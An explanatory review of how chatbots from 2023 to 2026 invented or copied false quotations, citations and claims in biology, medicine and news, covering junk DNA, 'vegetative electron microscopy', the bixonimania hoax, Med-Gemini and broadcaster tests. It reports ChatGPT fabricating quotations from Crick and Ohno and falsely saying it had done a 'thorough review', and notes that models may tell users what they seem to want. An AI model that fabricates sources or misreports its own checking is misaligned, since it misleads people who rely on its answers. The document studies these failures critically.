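In November, Moran (2023) again asked ChatGPT what junk DNA was and got much the same definition, as he reports in *ChatGPT is still making up quotations from scientists*. He then asked for direct quotations from scientists who had said that all non-coding DNA was junk. ChatGPT again chose Crick and Ohno, but attributed different quotations to them.

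ChatGPT claimed that Crick had written in a 1970 paper that "at least 90% of the DNA in any organism is useless". The figure resembles Ohno's real estimate, but Ohno was writing about mammals. The rest of the quotation describes identifying the genetic material as a future goal, although Crick and Watson had published the structure of DNA 17 years earlier. ChatGPT gave no title for the paper this time, but the words do not appear in Crick's paper on the central dogma.

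The new Ohno quotation, also from the book and again dated 1972, described junk sequences as "examples of 'selfish' DNA". The phrase is almost certainly an anachronism. In 1980 Orgel and Crick were still introducing the idea of selfish DNA to a wide audience, and wrote that the catch-phrase had been mentioned briefly twice before. They did not try to trace the idea to its origins, but noted that Richard Dawkins had sketched it in *The Selfish Gene* (1976).

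Moran found the Crick quotation suspicious and asked for the complete reference. ChatGPT apologized and wrote, "After a thorough review, I couldn't find a direct quote". When he asked for the Ohno reference, it corrected the book's date to 1970 but now described the quotation as a paraphrase of the general sentiment of Ohno's work.

The conversation shows no sign that any review took place. Chatbots were unreliable in 2023 when asked about their own references, and these withdrawals are not much better as evidence. The evidence against the quotations comes from the papers and the dates. The withdrawal of the Crick quotation was also misleading, because it suggested that he had been concerned mainly with the structure of DNA and had not set out a notion of junk DNA in this way. He did write about junk DNA ten years later, with Orgel. Moran worried that the average person would never ask for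 the reference.

A chatbot asked for Ohno's views could fairly have quoted a genuine remark from his 1972 talk, which Gallagher describes in *Junk Worth Keeping*. Ohno said the genome was "filled with the remains of extinct genes" and compared it to an earth full of extinct species. That quotation would still not have met Moran's request, because the only good answer was that Ohno never made the statement Moran asked for.

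Moran wanted to find out whether ChatGPT had improved since the spring, and he concluded that it had not. Two conversations are weak evidence for that. He did not record which model he used, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were available that year, so he may have tested the same model twice or two different models. He asked each question only once, and the wording changed between March and November. His requests also assumed that somebody had made the claim, which probably makes an invented quotation more likely than a neutral question would. The conversations do show that ChatGPT supplied false quotations from named scientists when asked, on two occasions about eight months apart. They are too few to show how often this happened, and a single true quotation in November would not have shown that the problem was fixed.

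### The mistake behind the quotations

ChatGPT's quotations changed between March and November, but in both conversations they were supposed to illustrate the same history, in which scientists used to think non-coding DNA was junk and recent discoveries proved them wrong. This error is copied from human sources, which are easy to find.

Makalowski, a biology professor who studies genomes, wrote in *Scientific American*'s *What is junk DNA, and what is it worth?* that Ohno coined the term in 1972 "to describe all noncoding sections of a genome". Scitizen's *Junk DNA* (2007) explained that Ohno used it much more narrowly, for copies of genes that mutation had degraded, and did not mean that the DNA's function was unknown. The confusion persists in IISc Connect's *Dark Side of the Genome* (2026), which describes junk DNA as DNA that does not code for any protein, and asks whether the 98% of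 the genome outside the coding part was "doing 'nothing'".

Moran argues that no knowledgeable scientist ever said all non-coding DNA was junk. That is hard to prove for everyone who worked on the subject, and scientists used the term more loosely than he suggests. National Geographic's *The Case for Junk DNA* notes that different scientists used "junk" for different things. But Moran is right about Ohno and Crick, the two men ChatGPT quoted. In their papers, both thought most of the genome was junk but made exceptions for non-coding DNA that does something.

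This case is an unusually clear example of two failures in one answer. The same false history recurs in the popular literature, so a model trained on that literature can repeat it in March and again in November. The literature apparently contained no quotation to support the history, so the chatbot invented a new one each time it was asked. Two conversations are a small sample, but the pattern is what we would expect if copied errors and invented quotations have different causes.

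### How much of the genome has a function

Biologists disagree about how much DNA is junk, so a chatbot can be wrong about the history and still take a defensible position on the science.

In *Ask Gemini*, Moran (2026) estimates that about 10% of the human genome is functional and the other 90% is junk. The functional part consists of 1–2% that codes for protein and about 8% that is non-coding. He gives more evidence in the comments below *Google AI references a "Biblical Genetics" video* (Moran, 2025): about 10% of the genome is similar enough across species to suggest that evolution has preserved it, natural selection is removing harmful mutations from about 10%, and biologists have direct evidence of function for less than 8%.

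The best-known challenge came in 2012 from ENCODE, a large consortium that set out to catalogue what all human DNA does and reported a function for 80% of it. Its laboratories mapped the sites where regulatory proteins attach to DNA, the chemical marks on it, and the regions that cells copy into RNA. The neurobiologist Athena Andreadis praised the experiments in Scientific American's *Junk DNA, Junky PR*, but objected that ENCODE used "functional" to mean only "biochemically active". Any stretch of artificial DNA will contain several sites where these proteins could attach, so finding one does not prove that the DNA matters to the organism. She also blamed journalists for treating junk, non-coding and regulatory DNA as the same thing. Palazzo and Gregory likewise report that critics found ENCODE's definition of function extremely loose.

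The 80% figure is now much less accepted as a measure of function, but the dispute has continued. An ENCODE scientist interviewed for Scientific American's *Hidden Treasures in Junk DNA* replied that regulatory elements follow different evolutionary rules from protein-coding ones. If so, a count based on what evolution has preserved could miss some of them. Andreadis criticised ENCODE but still thought that about 25% of human DNA was regulatory, which is well above Moran's total. A 2024 article quoted on Slashdot went much further, calling ENCODE "basically right" because dozens of other groups had also found that much of the genome produces non-coding RNA. In *Nils Walter disputes junk DNA*, Moran took nine posts to answer a single 2024 paper that argued against junk DNA.

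A chatbot that tells a reader most of the genome is functional can therefore be fairly criticized for giving only one side of an open argument. But the claim that scientists once thought all non-coding DNA was useless is false whichever side turns out to be right.

### Google's summaries in 2025

In his later checks, Moran found the copied error in products from 2025 and 2026. He did not ask for quotations again, so the checks don't show whether newer models still invent them. Finding out would require comparing the models' quotations with their sources.

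By March 2025, Google was placing an AI-written summary above its ordinary search results. Moran (2025) searched for "junk DNA" and described the results in *Google's "Generative AI" lies about junk DNA*. He got a summary stating that junk DNA "refers to non-coding DNA sequences" and makes up 98% of the human genome. The wording changed with every search, but each version he saw criticised the idea of junk DNA. He complained that the summary conflicted with Wikipedia's article and with part of the scientific literature. He wrote that a better program would first recognise that there are several points of view and summarise them, then work out which sources are reliable.

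In October 2025 Moran searched Google for "junk DNA" together with "2025". He reported that the summary now included the claim that junk DNA "is no longer considered junk", along with a video to explain why. The video was by Robert Carter, a creationist who has a doctorate in molecular biology and runs a site called Biblical Genetics. The same claim could have been drawn from mainstream sources. One of Moran's readers believed that the summaries draw on roughly the first page of search results. That would explain the video, and it would mean that retrieval can spread popular mistakes as well as correct them.

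Retrieval had produced a better answer at least once. Some time after the March 2023 post, a reader put Moran's question to Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Its answer included numbered sources and defined junk as DNA with no known biological function, without equating it with non-coding DNA.

Even some people who accept Moran's general view criticize that definition. In the October discussion, a reader named John Harshman found it at the top of the article in Grokipedia, an AI-produced encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. He objected that evolution has preserved many sequences whose function nobody knows, and that those are not junk. He suggested that letting AI write an encyclopedia might be a bad idea. Moran pointed out that the article was a copy of Wikipedia's, most of which he had written himself.

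The December search produced the worst of the three summaries. Google's text, reproduced in Moran (2025), *The scary future of AI*, described junk DNA as a historical term for non-coding DNA and stated that much of it, "around 98% in humans", was involved in complex biological functions. The 98% seems to be the share of the genome that is non-coding, mistaken for the share that is functional, and it is higher than even ENCODE's 80%. The summary did include the caveat that some fragments might be neutral. It recommended videos by Bruce Lipton, whom Moran calls a well-known kook; the Discovery Institute, a creationist organisation; and the American broadcaster PBS. Moran thought the PBS video only slightly better than the other two.

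Gert Korthof, a regular reader, asked how anyone could blame the AI. He wrote that *Science* and *Nature* had published many articles against junk DNA, so even the leading journals contain both good and bad science on the subject. Moran agreed that these journals publish bad science, but replied that a competent program should at least have found the papers on the other side. Korthof's argument is a good defence of a summary that doubts junk DNA, but a much weaker defence of the choice of videos.

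Korthof had made a different objection in 2023, when he told Moran that only humans can lie. Kubacka had told Davis much the same. Korthof was right that lying requires intention, but the quotations were still false.

Another reader tested Grok, xAI's chatbot, and reported that it did no better. A third, David Brown, asked ChatGPT 5.2 and mentioned Moran's name in the question. He described the first answer as "kind of somewhere in the middle". He then asked why language models are so biased towards the wrong answer, and thought the reply was quite good. The reply attributed the bias to a "massive asymmetry in textual volume versus epistemic weight", meaning that opponents of junk DNA write far more about it than the scientists who regard it as settled.

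Brown took this as a sign that newer models can reason about the subject if people question them instead of accepting the first reply. He may be right, but his first question revealed whose view he had in mind and his follow-up identified the wrong answer, so a model that just agreed with the user would have done equally well. ChatGPT's account of the bias is plausible and matches what researchers have found about copied errors, but a model has no special access to the reasons for its own mistakes.

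### Gemini in April 2026

In April 2026, Moran twice asked Google's Gemini, "What is the difference between junk DNA and non-coding DNA?" The first answer described non-coding DNA well. It listed regulatory sequences, RNA genes and the structural parts of chromosomes, and stressed that non-coding does not mean non-functional. Then it repeated the old history, in which scientists of the 1960s and 1970s believed that all DNA that did not code for protein was "garbage" until projects like ENCODE showed otherwise. It advised readers to avoid the term "junk DNA" and did not mention that anyone still defends it.

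Moran thought this so wrong that he asked again. The second answer began by noting that he had bookmarked his own blog, Sandwalk, which it described as a well-known champion of junk DNA. This time Gemini explained that "non-coding" is a description, while "junk" is a claim that the DNA gives the organism no selective advantage. It presented the amount of junk as a live debate between two camps. It oddly called the defenders of junk "Selectionists", although they think most of the genome is not under natural selection. The rest of the answer was much closer to Moran's own view.

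This answer included more than one point of view, so it met the standard Moran had set in March 2025 for a first sign of improvement. He wondered whether Gemini was giving him the best scientific answer or the one he seemed to want. Two answers can't show which, or how much the bookmark mattered, because answers to the same question vary anyway, as he had seen with Google's summaries. To find out, someone would have to ask the question many times, from accounts with and without the bookmark. If the bookmark caused the change, a student with no interest in Sandwalk would presumably still get the first answer.

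Readers who tried it got worse results. Korthof put the question to Google's AI search mode, which called junk DNA an older term "that is largely being retired" and said that researchers had applied it to the 98% of DNA they did not understand. Another reader got nearly the same reply from Gemini as Moran had at first, with the history wrong. The reader responded that 1.7% of the genome is coding, a significant part is regulatory, and most of the rest is junk. Gemini's next reply accepted this and described the first as only a simplified version that most people would understand.

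## Other false claims in biology and medicine, 2023 to 2026

Chatbots copied their false history of junk DNA from popular writing. Their other false claims in biology and medicine had different sources. Some were already in scientific papers, researchers planted others as a test, and a few seem to have started with the models themselves.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to make images of very small structures, but vegetative electron microscopy does not exist. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the term to two unrelated accidents. The first happened when two papers from the 1950s were digitised and the software read straight across the gap between the columns. In the 1959 paper shown in Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, this put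 "vegetative" next to "electron microscopy". The second was probably a translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, but two earlier models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Based on what is public about the training data, the most likely source is Common Crawl, an enormous archive of web pages.

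This is good evidence that the models had learned the phrase. But a snippet that leads up to it is a strong cue, so the test doesn't measure how often the phrase appears in answers to ordinary questions about microscopes.

Chatbots also did not put the phrase into all 22 papers that Google Scholar listed by April 2025. In November 2022, a pseudonymous Russian chemist reported finding it in a paper published before ChatGPT's release. Retraction Watch treats such phrases as a sign of paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers and sell places on the author list. An advertisement in Farsi had offered authorship of the paper the chemist reported. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, suspected that an older AI model had produced the phrase and that fraudsters had then copied it from one another.

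Springer Nature retracted the chemist's paper in 2024. When the phrase appeared in an Elsevier journal, the publisher at first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. Snoswell and colleagues point out that if developers deleted every page containing the phrase from their training data, they would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

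### Retracted stem cell papers

A retracted paper is a real publication that a journal has withdrawn, usually because its findings are unreliable, so a reference to one passes every check for fabrication. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and turned the conclusion of each into a question. One question was which study had concluded that certain particles released by bone marrow stem cells might help to treat glioblastoma, a brain cancer. They put each question to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3.

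| Out of 93 answers | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on a retracted paper | 74 (80%) | 1 (1%) | 69 (74%) |
| Mentioned the retraction | 46 (49%) | 0 | 32 (34%) |
| Gave a fabricated reference | 5 (5%) | 82 (88%) | 15 (16%) |

(One sentence of the paper gives 53 instead of 69 for Grok 3, but the table and the rest of the analysis use 69.)

The questions asked for the retracted papers, so each hit in the first row is a correct answer, and DeepSeek's single hit reflects a failure to find the papers rather than caution. The fault was presenting a retracted paper without a warning. By the table's figures, ChatGPT did this in 28 of its 74 answers and Grok in 37 of its 69. Someone who asked about a treatment rather than a particular study might get a different result.

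DeepSeek usually described the relevant biology at some length and then named a study that does not exist. In the second half of the test, it often added a surname, a journal and a year. The researchers found the retracted paper when they searched for some of the false titles, so a looser matching rule would count a few of the 82 as corrupted references.

Yao and colleagues also asked about 20 unretracted papers from the same journals and years. DeepSeek fabricated references for all 20, so retraction did not cause the problem. Grok gave the right title for 16 but made errors in the other details of three. ChatGPT identified eight of the first ten and supplied links to relevant articles for all of the second ten. None of the three models described any of these papers as retracted.

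The links suggest that ChatGPT was searching the web, at least by the end. If DeepSeek was answering from memory alone, part of the gap between 5% and 88% is due to search access rather than the models themselves.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. The disease supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about it and put two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that has not been peer reviewed. She told Rachel Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had expected some filter to stop the papers and had thought two blog posts were too few to have an effect.

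The papers are full of jokes. *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a randomised trial of "Fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for "its work in advanced trickery". Its lead author is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that means roughly "lying loser". The paper also contains errors that a specialist should catch without the jokes. It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which runs from green to red, and mentions skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types are numbered I to VI. Three of its nine references have the invented disease in their titles, so they can't be genuine.

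Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the invented disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Futurism reports that the search engine Perplexity also treated the disease as real.

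Some of these answers followed a question that named the disease, which can lead a model to treat it as real. Others followed a description of symptoms. When Osmanovic Thunström tried this, the chatbot first gave sensible suggestions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen time.

She had designed the experiment around Common Crawl and the way developers collect training data. But the April answers came within months of the first blog posts, and before the trial paper went online on 6 May. Developers usually take longer than that to release a model trained on new text, so the chatbots more likely found the pages through web search. If so, removing the pages could have stopped many of the false answers, whereas deleting a source doesn't remove a phrase that a model has already learned in training.

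Some human researchers also treated bixonimania as real. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. In their discussion, they describe bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and say that research on the mechanism is under way. The paper appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026. The server withdrew the trial paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues on 10 April, nearly two years after posting it.

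ChatGPT's answers were still inconsistent in spring 2026. Futurism reports that it told *Nature* the disease was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later presented it as real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. After *Nature* published its article on the experiment in April, several chatbots began to give correct answers. This is weak evidence that they had become better at judging sources, because a web search for the disease's name now returned articles about the hoax. A new invented disease with no press coverage would be a better test.

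### Real and fabricated citations in the question

Bixonimania probably seemed credible partly because there were papers about it. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested the effect of a citation alone. They took 110,282 claims, some true and some false, from existing collections on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They presented each claim to a model both without a citation and with one that gave an author, a journal or other venue, and a year. Half of the 220,564 prompts with citations had real ones and half had fabricated ones. A second model, which had the correct answer, judged whether each response was false. Its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,500.

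The table gives the share of responses that the judge marked as false, leaving out refusals, which were rare.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | False claim, no citation | Errors on false claims after adding a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% | No clear change |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% | Fewer |
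| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% | More |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% | Fewer |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% | More |

Fabricated citations raised every model's error rate on true claims, by about 3 to 22 percentage points. Khurana and colleagues write that every model had its highest error rate on true claims with fabricated citations, but by their own figures, two of the seven models, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2, made more errors on false claims with no citation.

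The results don't fit well with the idea that models defer to citations, since deference should reduce errors on true claims. For Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini, a fabricated citation increased errors on true claims and reduced them on false ones, as we would expect if the citation made the model more likely to reject any claim. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points, so the models were not simply detecting fakes. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini got worse on both true and false claims. Neither deference nor a tendency to reject claims explains that, and perhaps the extra text confused them.

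The effect was smallest for law and largest for general knowledge, where Llama and Claude Haiku gave false responses to about 77% of true claims with a fabricated citation. The prestige of the venue and the apparent nationality of the author made almost no difference. However, half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, so a model had good reason to object to many of them. The judge could only mark a response as false or not false, and it may have counted some reasonable objections to the citation as denials of the claim.

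The results without citations also roughly measure recent models' accuracy on such facts. For true and false claims combined, the error rate was 12% for Gemma 4 31B, 19% for GPT 5.4 mini, 25% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 31% for Gemma 3 4B. The claims cover law and general knowledge as well as science and medicine. The models tested include no flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best systems of 2026 may well do better.

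### Med-Gemini and the "basilar ganglia"

In May 2024 Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of models adapted for medicine, and presented a report that one of them had written on a head scan. The report mentioned an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is an area of dead tissue, but no part of the brain is called the basilar ganglia. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help to control movement, and the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem.

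The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google. Employees called it a typo, and the company changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without saying so. After Moore complained publicly, Google restored the original wording and added an explanation. The research paper, which has more than 50 authors, still contained the error in August 2025.

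In a caption in the blog post *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), Google describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data. If that is right, the model copied an existing error, much like "vegetative electron microscopy", rather than making the phrase up. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that he thought a hallucination was much more likely than a typo. Google's account seems plausible to the extent that the two words are easy to confuse in dictation. Counting how often "basilar ganglia" appears in the training reports would largely settle the question.

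People also disagreed about how much the error mattered. Google maintained that it did not change the meaning. The model had also found damage that the original radiologist missed. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the American hospital group Providence, called the mistake "super dangerous". Doctors usually treat a problem in the basal ganglia very differently from one in the basilar artery. A neurologist would probably guess which was meant, but Shah doubted that busy staff would review such text carefully.

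For *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), a radiologist compared the model's reports on 92 head and neck scans with the originals. Only 17% of the model's reports were as good or better, although 53% would have led to the right care for the patient. Among the reports with errors serious enough to affect care, where the original had no such error, about half missed something. The other half described things that were not there, including cysts and subdural haematomas (bleeding between the brain and the skull). These are clearer examples of invention than a wrong word, because a model can copy a word from other people's reports but not a finding about a particular patient. This was an early test with a single radiologist, and the model was given only one of the series of images from each scan.

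Small changes in a question can also produce a false finding. Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, asked Google's newer MedGemma what a rib X-ray showed. The model correctly identified the problem when she included the patient's age and gender, but described the same image as "a normal adult chest" when she left them out.

### Diagnoses and identifiers

Despite these errors, AI can do well at medical diagnosis. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which the company describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical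 emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

A system could diagnose diseases well and still give the wrong PMID for a paper about one of them. In a diagnosis, the symptoms and test results all bear on the same answer, so a system that starts with the wrong idea can drop it when the next result doesn't fit. The right answer is also usually a disease that appears in many texts. A PMID, by contrast, is an arbitrary serial number that nobody can work out from the paper's contents.

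Small uncertainties also add up. If a model has a 95% chance of recalling each digit of an eight-digit PMID correctly, and the digits are independent, it will get the whole number right only about 66% of the time (0.95 to the power of 8). Real models don't recall digits independently, but this illustration shows why a model that remembers a paper fairly well can still often get its identifier wrong. DeepSeek's answers about stem cells had a similar weakness, combining an account of the biology with a nonexistent title.

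Genetics has many facts of this arbitrary kind. GeneTuring, a benchmark that Hou and Ji published in 2023, has 12 tasks with 50 questions each. According to *GeneGPT* (2023), the tasks include giving a gene's official symbol when it is called by another name, naming the chromosome a gene is on, listing the genes linked to a disease, and identifying the species a stretch of DNA comes from. A closed-book model has to have memorized which chromosome a gene is on, because it can't work that out from what the gene does.

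Nine of the 12 tasks concern information in the databases of the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), the US agency that also runs PubMed. GeneGPT gives a language model access to these databases. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) lists the steps. For a gene's alternative name, the system searches the gene database and then fetches the matching record. For a stretch of DNA, it runs BLAST, a program that looks for similar sequences in known genomes. The model has to choose the right query and read the result, which is closer to the reasoning it is good at.

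*From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compares two systems with this access. A version of GeneGPT scored 0.92 out of 1 on gene names and 0.88 on locations, and the newer GenomAgent scored 0.98 on both. Scoring for these tasks requires an exact match. When the question is where a stretch of DNA belongs in the human genome, an answer with the right chromosome but the wrong position gets half a point, though it would not help a researcher who needed the exact position.

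## Chatbots that search the web, and whether their quotations match the source, 2024 to 2026

GeneGPT queries databases with orderly records for each gene, while chatbots that search the web draw on much messier material. By 2025 ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity could all search before answering and link to the pages they used. In tests from 2024 to 2026, many chatbots still made up quotations or references even with the source text available.

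### How retrieval works and where errors get in

The model first turns the user's question into a search query. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the software fetches some of them and adds their text to the question. The model then writes the answer as usual, but the text it continues from now includes the fetched pages. As it writes, it adds markers that the software displays as links.

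The fetched text makes the correct words much more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Unless the developer has added a separate copying step, the model generates a quotation word by word, like the rest of the answer, and can replace the original wording with a more common phrase. The model can also skip the search or ignore the results.

Journalists found errors at each of these points in a test run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Some errors began when the assistant chose the wrong page. When a user asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Gemini used a satirical radio segment to answer a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, much as Google's summary of junk DNA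 recommended a creationist's video.

In other cases the chatbot cited a good page but misreported its contents. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

Other answers changed the wording of a quotation. A union leader had told the BBC that her members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity kept nearly the same meaning but misquoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation".

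Finally, a model can answer from its training data and attach a largely unrelated link. Five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT was asked in Swedish who the Pope was and named Francis. It cited the Wikipedia article on Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, but the article does not contain that claim. The answer most likely came from training.

### Finding the article behind a quotation

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether chatbots with web search could identify the sources of genuine quotations. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes the test. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. They then asked eight chatbots for each article's headline, publisher,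 date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all.

The chatbots answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity's free version to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. CJR reported that in an earlier Tow Center test, published in November 2024, ChatGPT rarely declined to answer and hedged in only seven answers.

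Perplexity Pro, which cost $20 a month, and Grok 3, which cost $40, identified more articles correctly than the free versions. They also gave more wrong answers, because they attempted more queries. Copilot, by contrast, declined more queries than it answered.

More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 included links that led to error pages. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. Grok sometimes identified the right article but gave an address that did not exist. A link copied from the search results would normally work, so the model had probably generated the address itself, as a model without search does when it gives a DOI.

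Many of the publishers had requested that some of the chatbots' crawlers stay off their sites, so the chatbots could not always answer correctly, and the researchers expected them to decline in those cases. The researchers ran each query only once, and few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt. The test is a good measure of how these products behaved when a search failed, but the rates are nearly two years old and are weak evidence of how accurately a chatbot quotes a page it has found.

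### The broadcasters' tests of quotations

The BBC tested quotations more directly in December 2024. It lifted its usual block on chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about 100 news stories, and had journalists who knew the subjects rate the answers. The journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers, and 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced a factual error. Nieman Lab reports that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

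The EBU then organised a larger test with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of the four chatbots the same 30 questions and requested that they use its own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% contained significant inaccuracies. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, at least twice the share of any other chatbot, mainly because of poor sourcing.

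Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained a direct quotation, and 12% of those had a significant problem with the quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted the least. That leaves roughly 11% for ChatGPT and Perplexity together. Across all 2,709 answers, the rate was just under 5%.

The EBU's 12% and the BBC's 13% measure different things, so the lower figure does not show whether quotations became more or less accurate. The BBC counted quotations, and included any with changed wording. The EBU counted answers, so an answer with three bad quotations counted once, and minor changes may not have been rated significant.

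Some of the quotations seem to have no source. Gemini, answering in German, described the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", in quotation marks, but the page it cited does not contain the phrase. Answering a question about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed one quotation to the union and another to the city council, but the BBC could not find either anywhere.

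Strictly speaking, altered quotations are also invented, and some reverse an important detail. According to the German broadcaster ZDF, the European Parliament had stated that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed the ending to "remain unmet", which turned a statement of principle into a judgement about Türkiye. In one case, ChatGPT quoted a remark correctly but attributed it to President Zelensky, although the cited article named his economy minister as the speaker.

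ChatGPT was probably copying an error when it misquoted Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war". He had called the tariffs "a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. A web search might well have returned one of those reports, so it would not necessarily have prevented the error.

The EBU and BBC also compared the BBC's own sets of chatbot answers from the two rounds. The share with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a drop too large to be chance. The share with inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. This is not surprising for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o both times, though the BBC had switched from the business version to the free one. Some of the overall improvement came from Gemini, which declined 12 questions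 in the first round and none in the second.

The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) said the broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. A repeat would be valuable because the models they tested are now far behind the best. But when the EBU called for AI companies to answer for the accuracy of news in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures.

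### Clinical answers with a quotation for every claim

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reported a much more precise test of quotations. It examined whether a doctor could check a chatbot's answer without opening another document. To make this possible, every claim in the answer needs a quotation beside it, and the quotation must be genuine and cover the whole claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested these three requirements separately on 14 models.

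Their collection consisted of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They had a model write 222 clinical questions, each based on a particular subsection, so they knew the guidelines contained an answer. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, selected the relevant sections for each question. Every model tested received the same sections, so none could gain an advantage from better searching. The models were told to answer in short prose and, after each clinical claim, to name a section and copy a short quotation from it word for word.

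The researchers' software then compared each quotation with the section the model had cited. A quotation passed if it matched exactly, if it differed only in capitals, symbols or formatting, or if the model had marked a cut in the middle with an ellipsis. A genuine quotation credited to the wrong section would fail. This check is more reliable than a journalist's rating because it requires no judgement.

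Deciding whether a quotation supports a claim requires judgement, and the researchers used DeepSeek V4 Flash for this step. They gave it only the question, the claim and the matching quotations, and it rated the claim as fully supported, partly supported or not supported. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the model's ratings. Their labels agreed with the model's about as well as with each other's.

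| Model | Quotations that match the source | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by quotations | Claims supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.2% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
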